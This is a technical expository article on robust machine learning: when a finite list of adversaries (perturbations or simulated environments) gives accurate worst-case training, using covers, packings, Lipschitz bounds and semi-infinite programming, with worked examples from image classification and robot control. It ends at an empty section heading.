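# When a finite set of adversaries suffices: covers and packings in robust learning

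## Worst-case training, covers and packings

Robust learning is the part of machine learning that judges a model by how it performs under the worst conditions in some specified set, where ordinary learning looks at average performance. Write θ for whatever the learner controls, such as the weights of a neural network or the policy (the control rule) of a robot, and Θ for the set of its possible values, which has dimension n. Write φ for one attack, disturbance or environment, and call it an adversary. The set Φ of all the adversaries that the model should withstand has dimension d. A loss f(θ, φ) measures how badly model θ does against adversary φ, and robust training solves

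min over θ in Θ of F(θ), where F(θ) = max over φ in Φ of f(θ, φ).

F(θ) is the worst-case loss of the model. The inner problem is to find the maximum for a fixed θ, and the outer problem is to choose θ. Φ is usually continuous, so F(θ) is a maximum over infinitely many adversaries, and much of the theory concerns whether a finite list of them would suffice.

Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used them to train image classifiers. The adversary may change every pixel of an image by up to a fixed amount, small enough that a person would still see the same picture. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, a standard test case, φ consists of 784 pixel changes, so d = 784 and Φ is a cube. Each image has its own inner problem, and the learner minimises the average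 of the maxima. If that average is close to zero, hardly any image has an allowed perturbation that fools the network.

In a second example, from robotics, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a simulated two-legged walker that learns on carpet to still be able to walk on ice. Friction is one coordinate of φ, and the walker's mass could be another. (Work on robots usually states results for rewards, which are losses with the sign changed.) Pinto and colleagues thought it infeasible to list every way in which simulation and reality might differ, so they instead trained a second neural network to push on the walker's feet. This raises d from two to more than 5,000, the number of weights in that network. Short lists are still used for testing. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), for example, evaluates controllers of a double pendulum on a grid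 of nine environments, with three possible masses for each of the two poles.

The inner problem would be easy if f were concave (dome-shaped) in φ and Φ were convex. Every local maximum would then be a global one, and gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves φ a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest, would reach it. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues, 2019) proves that its training method converges to the robust optimum when the loss is concave in φ and convex in θ, but deep networks do not meet those conditions.

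Without concavity, ascent may stop at a peak that is not the highest. Suppose a walker's loss, as a function of friction between 0 and 1, has a peak of height 1 at 0.1, where the robot slips, and a lower peak of height 0.6 at 0.8, where its feet catch. A search that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.8 and puts the worst case at 0.6. Such a search can only underestimate the worst case, because the loss at any single φ is a lower bound on F(θ). The number of peaks can also grow exponentially with dimension. For example, if the loss is the squared length of φ, every corner of a cube centred at zero is a local maximum, and a 784-dimensional cube has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. In their experiments, Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima, spread widely apart. The losses at these maxima were similar, which is encouraging, but the experiments could not rule out an isolated peak much higher than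 the rest. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same obstacle in robot control, where gradient methods tend to settle in local optima.

Their remedy begins by replacing Φ with a finite list S = {φ₁, …, φₘ}. The learner then minimises

F_S(θ) = max over φ in S of f(θ, φ),

and the inner problem shrinks to m evaluations and a comparison. There are no peaks to miss and no gradient in φ to estimate. What can go wrong is that the list omits an adversary that matters. Since S is part of Φ, F_S(θ) never exceeds F(θ). The finite problem is therefore a relaxation of the full one, as Bigi and Tomassini (2026), in *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization*, note for a wider class of problems, and its optimal value is no larger than the true one. A finite list can make a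 model look safer than it is, but never more dangerous.

### Covers, packings and nets

One way to choose S is to leave no adversary far from the list. That requires a distance on Φ, and a loss that changes gradually with distance. The loss has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(θ, φ) − f(θ, φ′)| ≤ L · dist(φ, φ′) for every θ and every pair φ, φ′.

A step of length r then changes the loss by at most Lr, so if every adversary lies within r of the list, F_S is at most Lr below F.

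An r-cover of Φ is a set of points of Φ such that every point of Φ is within distance r of at least one of them. An r-packing is a set of points of Φ any two of which are more than r apart. The covering number N(r) is the size of the smallest r-cover, and the packing number M(r) is the size of the largest r-packing. In robust training, the points of a cover should lie in Φ, though some definitions don't require this. A point outside Φ is an attack that the model need not withstand, and including it could make F_S larger than F.

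If friction ranges from 0 to 1 and r = 0.1, the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover. Four values cannot cover the range, because each covers an interval of length at most 0.2, so N(0.1) = 5. A packing can hold ten values, spaced slightly more than 0.1 apart, but not eleven, so M(0.1) = 10.

An r-packing is maximal if no other point of Φ can be added without coming within r of a member. Packings are useful because every maximal r-packing is also an r-cover. If it left some point φ uncovered, φ would be more than r from every member and could be added, which contradicts maximality. A maximal packing need not be the largest. The five friction values above are more than 0.1 apart and no sixth can be added, so they form a maximal 0.1-packing with half as many points as the largest one.

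The covering and packing numbers bound each other:

M(2r) ≤ N(r) ≤ M(r).

The right-hand inequality holds because the largest r-packing is maximal and hence an r-cover. For the left-hand inequality, each point of any 2r-packing lies within r of some point of any r-cover. Two packing points cannot share a cover point, because by the triangle inequality they would then be within 2r of each other, so the cover has at least as many points as the packing. For friction with r = 0.1, the inequalities are 5 ≤ 5 ≤ 10.

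The argument about maximal packings also gives a procedure for building a cover, described in Vershynin's graduate textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025). The procedure starts with any point φ₁ in Φ and keeps adding points more than r from all those already chosen until none remains. If Φ is compact (in Euclidean space, closed and bounded), the procedure stops, because N(r/2) is finite and no r-packing can have more than N(r/2) points. The chosen points form a packing by construction and a cover because that packing is maximal, and there are between N(r) and M(r) of them whatever the choices. The laborious step is finding another point more than r from all the chosen ones, or establishing that none exists. Searching a fine grid of candidates works well enough in two or three dimensions, but the search is hard in hundreds of dimensions.

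The choice of distance can also be an obstacle. Dong and colleagues define the distance between two adversaries as the largest difference in reward they cause over all policies in Θ, which automatically makes L equal to 1. But computing this distance means searching all of Θ. They concede that even checking whether two adversaries are far enough apart is difficult, and that building a packing this way is therefore intractable.

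The word "net" has more than one meaning. Vershynin and the lecture notes *Random Process and Metric Entropy* (Chen and Wang, 2022) use "ε-net" to mean an ε-cover. Dong and colleagues require it to be an ε-packing as well. Here a net is a finite cover, whether or not it is also a packing. In computational geometry, as in *A non linear lower bound for planar epsilon nets*, an ε-net is a finite set that meets every region of probability at least ε in a given family. This usage belongs to the study of random samples, and its ε is a probability, not a distance. The name "hitting-set net" distinguishes this kind of net from a cover.

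### Counting points by volume

How large N(r) must be follows from comparing volumes. Let Φ be a ball of radius R in d dimensions, where volume grows as the d-th power of the radius. If N(r) balls of radius r cover Φ, their total volume is at least that of Φ, so N(r) · r^d ≥ R^d. For an upper bound, take a largest r-packing. The balls of radius r/2 around its points do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2, so M(r) · (r/2)^d ≤ (R + r/2)^d. Since N(r) ≤ M(r), the two estimates combine into

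(R/r)^d ≤ N(r) ≤ (1 + 2R/r)^d.

The same bounds hold in any norm, provided that one norm defines both the ball and the distance.

When r is a tenth of R, covering a disc takes between 100 and 441 points, and covering a three-dimensional ball takes between 1,000 and 9,261. In ten dimensions the range is 10^10 to about 1.7 × 10^13. For the cube of pixel changes, the lower bound is exact whenever R/r is a whole number, because a cube of side 2R divides into (R/r)^d cubes of side 2r. Even r = R/2, which fixes each pixel change only to within half its maximum permitted size, requires 2^784 perturbations of a single image of a digit. The count also grows when the shape of Φ doesn't match the distance. Chen and Wang calculate that covering a cube with Euclidean balls takes roughly (√d)^d times as many balls as covering a Euclidean ball.

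Some sets of perturbations have much smaller covers, even in high dimension. Suppose the absolute changes to all pixels can sum to at most 1. The allowed perturbations then form a polytope with 2d corners, each of which changes a single pixel by 1 or −1. Vershynin proves that a polytope with V corners inside the Euclidean unit ball has a cover of at most V^k points at radius 1/√k, for any whole number k. With d = 784 and k = 4, the bound is 1,568^4, or about 6 × 10^12 points at radius 1/2. That is still far too many to train on, but the full Euclidean unit ball needs at least 2^784 points at the same radius.

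### Three senses of "suffices"

Whether a finite list suffices depends on what one wants from it. Let θ_S be a model that minimises F_S. There are three things to ask for, exactly or within some tolerance:

- (a) The list gives the right worst-case loss at every θ, so that F_S(θ) = F(θ) throughout Θ.
- (b) The list gives the right optimal value, so that min F_S = min F.
- (c) The model trained on the list is robust to all of Φ, so that F(θ_S) is as low as min F.

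Accuracy at every θ delivers the other two. If F_S(θ) ≥ F(θ) − e for every θ, then min F_S is at most e below min F, and

F(θ_S) ≤ F_S(θ_S) + e ≤ min F + e,

so the trained model is within e of the best possible. This is more than training strictly needs, since a list could badly misjudge models that nobody would choose and still lead to a good one.

Much of the classical theory guarantees only the right optimal value, not the solutions that attain it. The theory belongs to semi-infinite programming, the study of optimisation problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. Robust training takes this form if one adds a variable t and minimises it subject to f(θ, φ) ≤ t for every φ in Φ. In *Semi-infinite programming, duality, discretization and optimality conditions*, Shapiro (2008) calls a problem reducible if some finite subset of the constraints has the same optimal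 value as the full problem, and discretizable if finite subsets can have optimal values arbitrarily close to it.

Training on a subset of the adversaries can give the correct optimal value without producing a robust model. For example, let θ range over [0, 1] and let Φ contain two adversaries, with f(θ, 1) = 1/2 and f(θ, 2) = θ. The true worst-case loss is the larger of 1/2 and θ, and its minimum is 1/2, at any θ up to 1/2. The list {1} gives the same optimal value, but its loss is 1/2 for every θ, so training on it may end at θ = 1, where the true worst-case loss is 1.

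The failure here comes from ties. When min F_S and min F are exactly equal, any θ that minimises F also minimises F_S, so if F_S has only one minimiser, that model is robust. When the two values are only approximately equal, a unique minimiser of F_S need not be robust. For example, if the first loss becomes f(θ, 1) = 1/2 − θ/100, the only minimiser for the list {1} is θ = 1, with value 0.49, while the true optimum is about 0.495. The values differ by only about 0.005, but the selected model still has a worst-case loss of 1. Training on a list can also find a robust model but give the wrong value. If f(θ, 1) = θ² and f(θ, 2) = θ² + 1, training on {1} gives θ = 0, which minimises the worst-case loss, but the training value is 0 and the worst-case loss is 1.

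Numerical methods therefore check a solution before accepting it. The procedure in the NEOS Guide's *Discretization Methods*, an online reference page on optimisation, solves the finite problem and then tests the solution against the whole index set, within a fixed tolerance. In robust training the test amounts to computing F(θ_S), which brackets the optimum:

F_S(θ_S) ≤ min F ≤ F(θ_S).

If the two ends differ by at most e, we know the optimal value to within e and have a model within e of the best. The check requires solving the inner problem in full over Φ, which the list was meant to avoid, but only at a single θ rather than at every step of training.

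## A fixed net of adversaries: error bound and number needed

If the loss has a known Lipschitz constant, a cover chosen before training makes that last search over Φ unnecessary. Let S be an r-cover of Φ, and suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L in φ for every θ. Then at every θ

F(θ) − Lr ≤ F_S(θ) ≤ F(θ).

The right-hand inequality holds because S is part of Φ. For the left-hand one, fix θ and let ψ be an adversary that attains the maximum F(θ). Some φᵢ in S lies within r of ψ, so F_S(θ) ≥ f(θ, φᵢ) ≥ f(θ, ψ) − Lr = F(θ) − Lr. The same bound holds for every θ, although ψ and φᵢ may change with θ.

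With e = Lr, the optimal value of the finite problem is therefore at most Lr too low, and its exact minimiser θ_S satisfies F(θ_S) ≤ min F + Lr. Real training stops short of the exact minimum. If it ends at a model θ̂ whose loss on the list is δ above min F_S, then

F(θ̂) ≤ F_S(θ̂) + Lr = min F_S + δ + Lr ≤ min F + δ + Lr.

The two errors add. For a neural network, δ is usually unknown because computing it would require the global minimum of F_S. Bigi and Tomassini note that existing semi-infinite methods often rely on global minimisers, and they settle for convergence to stationary points, where the first-order conditions for a minimum hold. But the first inequality is useful even when δ is unknown. Computing F_S(θ̂) takes only m evaluations, and adding Lr gives an upper bound on the model's worst-case loss, however well or badly it was trained. If a controller's largest loss on the list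 is 0.3 and Lr = 0.1, no adversary in Φ can push its loss above 0.4.

Royset and Pee (2011), in *Rate of Convergence Analysis of Discretization and Smoothing Algorithms*, prove the same bound in the form LK/m^(1/d) for a list of m adversaries, where K is a constant that depends on Φ and the layout of the list. For a uniform grid on the unit cube with Euclidean distance, K = √d. They cite the method's few assumptions as an advantage. The loss need not be concave in φ, and Φ need not be convex. The theorem applies even to a simulator whose code cannot be differentiated, provided the loss changes gradually with the simulator's settings. The m evaluations are independent, so they can run in parallel.

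### How many adversaries

To keep the error within ε, take r = ε/L. The list then needs N(ε/L) adversaries, and if Φ is a ball of radius R, the volume bounds become

(LR/ε)^d ≤ N(ε/L) ≤ (1 + 2LR/ε)^d.

For example, suppose a robot's mass and friction each range from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values. Let the distance between two environments be the larger of the differences in these two multiples (the sup norm), and let L = 2. An error of ε = 0.1 requires r = 0.05. The ten multiples 0.55, 0.65, …, 1.45 come within 0.05 of every number in the range, so combining ten masses with ten frictions gives a cover of 100 adversaries. No smaller cover exists, because each adversary covers an area of at most 0.01 and the total area is 1.

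With ten such parameters, the same spacing requires 10^10 adversaries. If one evaluation takes a millisecond, going through the list of 100 takes a tenth of a second, while going through 10^10 takes nearly four months, and training may need thousands of passes. Fixed lists are even less practical for images, since an image of a single digit has 784 pixels that can change. Royset and Pee say that practitioners mainly use fixed lists in engineering design, where there are few uncertain quantities, such as time, frequency or temperature. The NEOS Guide also describes such methods as efficient only in low dimension.

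A longer list of adversaries also increases the computation in each training step, so a fixed amount of computation has to be divided between adversaries and iterations. The subgradient method, a form of gradient descent, works even though a maximum of several functions can have kinks. For a loss that is convex in θ, its error after n iterations is of order 1/√n, and each iteration evaluates all m adversaries. Halving both this error and the error from using a finite list takes four times as many iterations and 2^d times as many adversaries. The total work rises 16-fold for two parameters and 4,096-fold for ten.

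More powerful optimisers converge in fewer iterations but may scale worse with the length of the list. In *On Some Topics in Semi-Infinite Programming*, Still (2005) estimates that solving a linear problem on a grid by an interior-point method takes work of order (1/r)^(3d), up to a logarithmic factor. Halving r multiplies the work by 64 in two dimensions and by about a billion in ten. Royset and Pee find that gradient methods, which need less computation per iteration, sometimes give the better overall rate for this reason.

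Fewer adversaries can suffice when some parameters affect the loss less than others. Suppose the loss changes by at most 1.8 per unit of friction and 0.2 per unit of mass. In the sup norm L is still 2, but the spacing can now differ between friction and mass. With 18 evenly spaced frictions and two masses, every environment is within 1/36 of a listed friction and within 1/4 of a listed mass. The error is at most 1.8/36 + 0.2/4 = 0.1, as before, with 36 adversaries instead of 100.

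### Why a shorter list can fail

Suppose that a list is not an r-cover, so that some adversary φ₀ lies farther than r from every member. Consider the loss

f(θ, φ) = max(0, L(r − dist(φ, φ₀))),

which is the same for every θ. Its graph is a tent of height Lr over φ₀ that comes down to zero at distance r. The loss has Lipschitz constant L, because by the triangle inequality a step of length s changes the distance to φ₀ by at most s. Every listed adversary stands outside the tent, so F_S = 0 while F = Lr.

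If the nearest member is at distance r′ > r, a wider tent of height Lr′ is also zero on the whole list, so the error is strictly greater than Lr. A list therefore has error at most ε for every L-Lipschitz loss exactly when it is an ε/L-cover. The shortest such list has N(ε/L) members, which is at least M(2ε/L) by the inequality between covers and packings. The packing number is the more convenient lower bound because a single packing rules out every shorter list. In the mass-and-friction example, ten values spaced slightly more than 0.1 apart fit into each range, which gives a packing of 100 environments, so no list of 99 is enough.

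The omission can also make training choose the worse model. Let Θ contain two models. The first has the tent of height Lr′ as its loss, and the second has the constant loss L(r′ − r) against every adversary. On the list, the first model has loss 0 and the second has a positive loss, so training chooses the first. Its true worst-case loss is Lr′, exactly Lr more than the second model's.

Choosing adversaries one at a time, based on the losses already observed, does not save evaluations in the worst case, even for a single fixed θ. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves that for L-Lipschitz functions on a d-dimensional unit cube with the sup norm, any method that uses only function values needs at least (L/2ε)^d evaluations to come within ε of the optimum. The result is for minimisation, but the argument also works for maximisation. Divide the cube into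 p^d smaller cubes of side 1/p, and let every evaluation return zero. After fewer than p^d evaluations, at least one small cube has no evaluated point in its interior. A tent function of height L/2p fits inside that cube and agrees with every value returned so far, so those values cannot rule it out.

For L = 2, ε = 0.1 and d = 2, Nesterov's bound is 100 evaluations, the same as the length of the fixed list. This is perhaps the best argument for a fixed net, because in the worst case finding the maximum for just one model takes that many evaluations, while the same list works for all models.

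Most losses are much easier than Nesterov's, which is zero almost everywhere with one hidden spike. For any particular Lipschitz loss, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) show that the number of evaluations needed to find an approximate maximiser and certify its accuracy is nearly proportional to

∫ dφ / (max f − f(φ) + ε)^d,

where the integral runs over Φ. If f is flat, the integrand is 1/ε^d everywhere, and the count is as large as for a grid. If f falls steadily away from a single peak, most of Φ contributes little, and the integral grows only like log(1/ε). But the savings come from concentrating evaluations near the peak, which moves as θ changes. A list fixed in advance cannot follow it, though a list grown during training might.

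### Smooth losses and the boundary of Φ

The tent has a sharp tip, whereas a smooth loss is flat at its peak, so missing the peak slightly costs less. Suppose that the second derivative of f in φ, along any line traversed at unit speed, is at most β in absolute value. Suppose also that the maximiser ψ lies in the interior of Φ and that the line segment from ψ to the nearest list member stays in Φ. The first derivative is zero at ψ, so Taylor's theorem gives

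F(θ) − F_S(θ) ≤ βr²/2.

An error of ε now allows r = √(2ε/β), and the number of adversaries grows like (1/ε)^(d/2) instead of (1/ε)^d.

If β = 20 in the mass-and-friction example, an error of 0.1 allows r = 0.1. Five values of each parameter are then enough (0.6, 0.8, …, 1.4), which gives 25 adversaries instead of 100. The advantage grows with the accuracy required. For ε = 0.001, the smooth bound gives 2,500 adversaries and the Lipschitz bound gives a million. With ten parameters and ε = 0.1, smoothness reduces the number from 10^10 to 5^10, or about 9.8 million. This is about a thousand times smaller but still exponential in d.

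The worst case is often at the edge of Φ, such as the heaviest load or the most slippery floor, where the first derivative need not be zero. Suppose the loss is twice the friction, and friction goes up to 1.5. The loss has no curvature, so βr²/2 would be zero, but if the largest friction on the list is 1.4, the estimated maximum is 2.8 instead of 3. The error of 0.2 equals the full Lr bound. Adding the endpoint 1.5 to the list removes this error.

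In two dimensions, adding the corners may not be enough, because the peak can lie partway along an edge, where the derivative along the edge is zero but the derivative across it may not be. A list member on the same edge within r of the peak brings the error back to βr²/2, because the step between the two runs entirely along the edge. The list therefore has to cover the interior, every edge and every corner separately. A grid that includes the endpoints does this. Using the six values 0.5, 0.7, …, 1.5 for each parameter keeps r = 0.1 and gives 36 adversaries instead of 25, or about 60 million instead of 9.8 million for ten parameters. The bound is a little larger for curved boundaries. If Φ is a Euclidean ball of radius R and the peak is on its surface, list members that cover the surface at radius r leave an error of at most (β + L/R)r²/2, which is still of order r².

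These rates come from semi-infinite programming. Still (2001), in *Discretization in semi-infinite programming*, shows how the rate of convergence depends on whether the grid includes boundary points in a suitable way. Ahmed, Dür and Still (2013), in *Copositive Programming via Semi-Infinite Optimization*, work out an example with explicit constants. The adversary chooses a vector z with non-negative entries that sum to 1, and the learner must choose a matrix A from a given family so that zᵀAz ≥ 0 for every such z. These vectors form a simplex (a triangle when z has three entries). Ahmed and colleagues divide it into smaller simplices and impose the constraint only at their vertices, so the finite list automatically includes points on every face. Any solution of the finite problem then violates the full constraint by at most half the norm of A times the square of the longest edge. The problem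 is still NP-hard in general, even though the functions are quadratic and therefore smooth, so smoothness does not remove the difficulty of high dimension.

Semi-infinite theory also bounds how far the finite problem's solution is from a true one. Suppose that near its minimisers F rises at least as fast as the p-th power of the distance,

F(θ) ≥ min F + c · (distance from θ to the nearest minimiser)^p,

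where p = 1 describes a V-shaped minimum and p = 2 a rounded bowl. Since F(θ_S) is at most min F + Lr, a θ_S in this neighbourhood lies within (Lr/c)^(1/p) of a minimiser. Shapiro gives this rate for general semi-infinite problems that satisfy a regularity condition, which robust training meets automatically because raising the extra variable t relaxes every constraint at once. If the loss is smooth and all the worst adversaries at the optimum are interior, the distance shrinks like r^(2/p), a result that Shapiro credits to Still for the case of a single minimiser.

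*Regularized Weighted Chebyshev Approximations for Support Estimation* (2019) applies this theory to estimating how many distinct values a distribution can take. The constraints depend on one number in an interval, and the optimal value computed on a uniform grid converges at a rate of r². The solution converges at the same rate if the minimum is V-shaped. A rounded minimum requires a smaller r for the same accuracy in the solution. Without the smooth bound, halving the distance to the minimiser then requires dividing r by four, which takes 16 times as many adversaries in two dimensions and about a million times as many in ten. This distance matters less for neural networks, because very different weights can compute the same function and the goal is a low F(θ_S).

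### Distance measured by the loss

All these counts depend on the distance, which so far has come from the units of mass and friction. The distance that Dong and colleagues use, restated for losses, needs no units:

D(φ, φ′) = max over θ in Θ of |f(θ, φ) − f(θ, φ′)|.

L is 1 when distance is measured by D, so a list that covers Φ at radius ε in D has error at most ε. D is at most L times the original distance, where L takes its value for the original distance. Any ε/L-cover in the original distance is therefore an ε-cover in D, so using D never requires a longer list.

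The list of adversaries sometimes gets much shorter. A block sliding to a halt on a level floor slows down at a rate proportional to friction, whatever its mass. If the loss depends only on the stopping distance, environments that differ only in mass are at distance zero in D, so ten friction values cover the same environments as 100 mass-friction pairs. D also applies to adversaries that have no natural coordinates, such as robots with different numbers of legs.

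A cover in D is sufficient but may contain more adversaries than necessary. Let f(θ, φ) = θ² + φ with φ between 0.5 and 1.5. Then D(φ, φ′) = |φ − φ′|, and a cover at radius 0.1 needs five members, but the single adversary φ = 1.5 gives the exact worst case for every θ. The list only has to contain, for each θ, an adversary almost as harmful as the worst, so it can omit the mild ones and any adversaries similar to them. This is consistent with the tent argument, which applies to lists that must work for every L-Lipschitz loss, whereas D is defined for one particular f.

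On the order of 1/ε sufficiently different adversaries are enough when Φ is one-dimensional and the loss is Lipschitz. Dong and colleagues state the same count for bounded rewards, but boundedness alone doesn't guarantee it. Suppose there are k models and k adversaries, and the loss is 1 when model i meets adversary i and 0 otherwise. All losses lie between 0 and 1, and any two adversaries are at distance 1. A list that omits adversary i gives model i a worst-case loss of 0 instead of 1. Estimating every model's worst-case loss to within any ε below 1 therefore requires all k adversaries, and k can be arbitrarily large.

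Because computing D requires a search over Θ, researchers have looked for substitutes that need less computation. *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Power System Stochastic Operation* (2024) compares two scenarios only through their optimal decisions. Its distance is the extra cost of using the second scenario's best decision in the first, plus the extra cost of the reverse. Once the best decision for each scenario is known, each distance takes only four evaluations. The method is meant for average costs and can fail in the worst case. Let f(θ, 1) = θ², f(θ, 2) = θ² + 1 and f(θ, 3) = (θ − 1)² + 0.5. The first two adversaries have the same best response, θ = 0, so the distance between them is zero and one could replace the other. But training on {1, 3} gives θ = 0.75, which has a worst-case loss of 1.5625 over all three adversaries. The robust optimum is θ = 0.25, with a worst-case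 loss of 1.0625.

### Bounding L for a neural network

Since D takes so much computation, a practical guarantee usually needs a value for L. The number of adversaries in the list grows like L^d, so overestimating L by a factor of ten makes the list 100 times as long in two dimensions and 10^10 times as long in ten. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

When φ perturbs the input of a network, the simplest bound on L is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' matrices. Each layer applies a matrix and then an activation function, whose slope is usually at most 1, so the layer stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of its matrix. The product is often far too large, because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the same direction as the layer before it. For example, if one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does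 the opposite, each has norm 2 and the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. With ten layers of norm 2, the product is 1,024, whatever the true constant is.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes a trade-off among speed, tightness and scale. Computing layer norms is fast but gives loose bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant. CLEVER extrapolates from the steepest slopes found in a sample. Its estimate is often close to the true constant but is not a guaranteed bound, so it cannot support the Lr theorem. LipMIP gives the exact constant on a bounded region for networks with ReLU activations, which set negative inputs to zero, but it requires much more computation.

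LipSDP lies between these extremes. It solves an optimisation problem over matrices to find the smallest L it can certify from the weight matrices and the range of the activations' slopes. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a version of this test and obtains tighter bounds than the product of norms. However, the matrix problem grows with depth, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes it as demanding in time and memory for deep networks. A faster method called ECLipsE gives bounds almost as tight in experiments.

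*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends this approach to local constants, which bound the slope only within a chosen region of inputs. A local constant is enough for a list, since no adversary lies outside Φ. The tests used random networks with five inputs and two outputs, and gave each method a ten-minute limit. SeqLip, an older method, failed on networks of only five layers. The running time of the LipSDP variants rose rapidly with network size, while the fastest ECLipsE variant ran almost instantly. These networks are tiny by current standards, but five inputs is about as many as a fixed net can handle.

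If φ is a setting in a simulator, a bound on the network alone is not enough. The controller's output changes the robot's state, which becomes the controller's next input, so the effect of a small difference in friction can grow over time. If each step enlarges differences in state by 5%, an initial difference grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. A good controller damps such differences, but a bound that holds for every θ must allow for bad controllers. If the loss depends only on whether the robot falls, the loss jumps as φ varies, and no finite L exists.

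The requirement that L hold for every θ matters even in simple problems. López and Still (2007), in *Semi-infinite programming*, give an example that amounts to the loss f(θ, φ) = −φθ, with φ between 0 and 1 and θ any real number. The adversary φ = 0 keeps F(θ) from falling below zero, so min F = 0. If the list omits it and its smallest member is 0.01, then F_S(θ) = −0.01θ for positive θ, which has no minimum. The slope in φ is |θ|, which has no upper bound over Θ. Restricting θ to [−T, T] makes the theorem apply again, with L = T. Neural networks have the same problem, since multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes the output ten times as steep.

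One solution is to limit L during training. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constraint do this directly, but the constraint shrinks Θ, so the best achievable robust loss may be higher. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (2025) controls L indirectly, through the learning rate. It proves that if the rate decays quickly enough, then with high probability the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network stays below a fixed bound throughout gradient descent. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* lists how L evolves during training as an open problem.

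Another solution is to estimate L after training. Write L(θ) for the Lipschitz constant of the loss in φ at a particular model. If θ_S minimises F_S exactly, then

F(θ_S) ≤ F_S(θ_S) + L(θ_S)r ≤ min F + L(θ_S)r.

The second inequality uses only the fact that min F_S never exceeds min F, so estimating the Lipschitz constant of the trained network, L(θ_S), is enough to show that the network is nearly optimal. No estimate is needed for other models, and imperfect training adds δ as before. However, the developer cannot know in advance whether the list is fine enough. Training on the list does not penalise a steep peak between two listed adversaries, so L(θ_S) may be large. The developer can then train again on a finer list, but the new model has a new Lipschitz constant, which may be even larger.

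## Convex problems: when a few adversaries are enough

For some losses the net does not have to be fine, because the shape of the loss determines where its maximum can lie. Suppose that f is convex (bowl-shaped) in φ and that Φ is a polytope with corners v₁, …, v_k. Every adversary in Φ is a weighted average of the corners, φ = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Convexity gives

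f(θ, φ) ≤ λ₁f(θ, v₁) + … + λ_k f(θ, v_k) ≤ max over i of f(θ, vᵢ),

so no adversary does more damage than the worst corner. The list of corners has no error at any θ, however steep the loss is.

The length of this list depends on the shape of Φ. If the absolute changes to all pixels can sum to at most 1, Φ is an ℓ1 ball with 2d corners. An image of a digit then requires 1,568 adversaries, compared with about 6 × 10^12 in Vershynin's cover at radius 1/2. If each coordinate has its own limit, Φ is a cube (an ℓ∞ ball) with 2^d corners. This gives four environments for mass and friction, and 1,024 for ten such parameters, compared with 10^10 in the fixed net. For 784 pixels there are 2^784 corners, and the worst one can be hard to find even when the loss is convex, since maximising a convex quadratic over a cube is NP-hard. A Euclidean ball has no corners, and any point on its surface can be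 the only worst case for some convex loss, so no finite list is exact for every convex loss.

Convexity in φ is a strong assumption. It holds when a convex loss, such as the squared error, is applied to an output that is linear in φ. It fails for the walker whose loss peaks at a friction of 0.1, because a convex loss would peak at a corner of the friction range, 0 or 1.

### Linear predictors

A linear predictor outputs w·x, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Suppose the attacker can add any φ with norm at most ρ to the input. The output then changes by w·φ, and the largest possible change is ρ‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the maximum of w·φ over all φ of norm at most 1. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to ρ, the best attack moves every pixel by ρ in the direction of its weight's sign, and ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights. For the Euclidean norm, ‖w‖\* is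 the Euclidean length of w.

In regression with target y, the attacker pushes the output further from y in whichever direction it already errs. The worst-case squared error is therefore

(|w·x − y| + ρ‖w‖\*)².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives a dual-norm formula of this kind. It replaces 2^d evaluations with a sum of d terms, so the adversaries don't have to be listed. Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a penalty ρ²‖w‖\*² on the weights and a cross term 2ρ‖w‖\*|w·x − y|. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out the resemblance to ridge regression and the lasso, two standard methods that penalise large weights. Robust training differs from them in the cross term, which penalises large weights more heavily on examples the model fits badly.

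A list that had to be exact for every w could not leave out a single corner of the cube. If all the weights are 1 or −1, the only maximiser of w·φ is the corner with the same signs as w. But a much looser requirement allows a coarse net. Let Φ be the unit ball of some norm, let f = w·φ, and let S be an r-cover of Φ in that norm with r < 1. Then

F_S ≤ F ≤ F_S / (1 − r).

To prove the second inequality, let ψ attain the maximum, so that w·ψ = ‖w‖\* = F. Some φᵢ in S lies within r of ψ, and w·(ψ − φᵢ) ≤ r‖w‖\* by the definition of the dual norm. So F_S ≥ w·φᵢ ≥ F − rF, and dividing by 1 − r gives the result.

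The proof needs no separate Lipschitz constant because the Lipschitz constant of w·φ is F itself. Larger weights make the loss steeper, but they raise the worst case in the same proportion, so the relative error stays the same. A model that minimises F_S has a worst-case loss of at most min F / (1 − r). With r = 1/2, this is at most twice the minimum.

High dimension remains an obstacle. The volume bound allows up to 5^d adversaries at r = 1/2, and for the Euclidean ball exponential growth is unavoidable at this accuracy. Any one φ in the ball satisfies w·φ ≥ 1/2 for at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the unit vectors w, so a list that comes within a factor of two of the maximum for every w needs at least e^(d/8) adversaries. For d = 784, that is more than 10^42. The 1,568 adversaries that each change a single pixel by 1 or −1 are guaranteed to come only within a factor of √784 = 28.

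### Losses convex in the model

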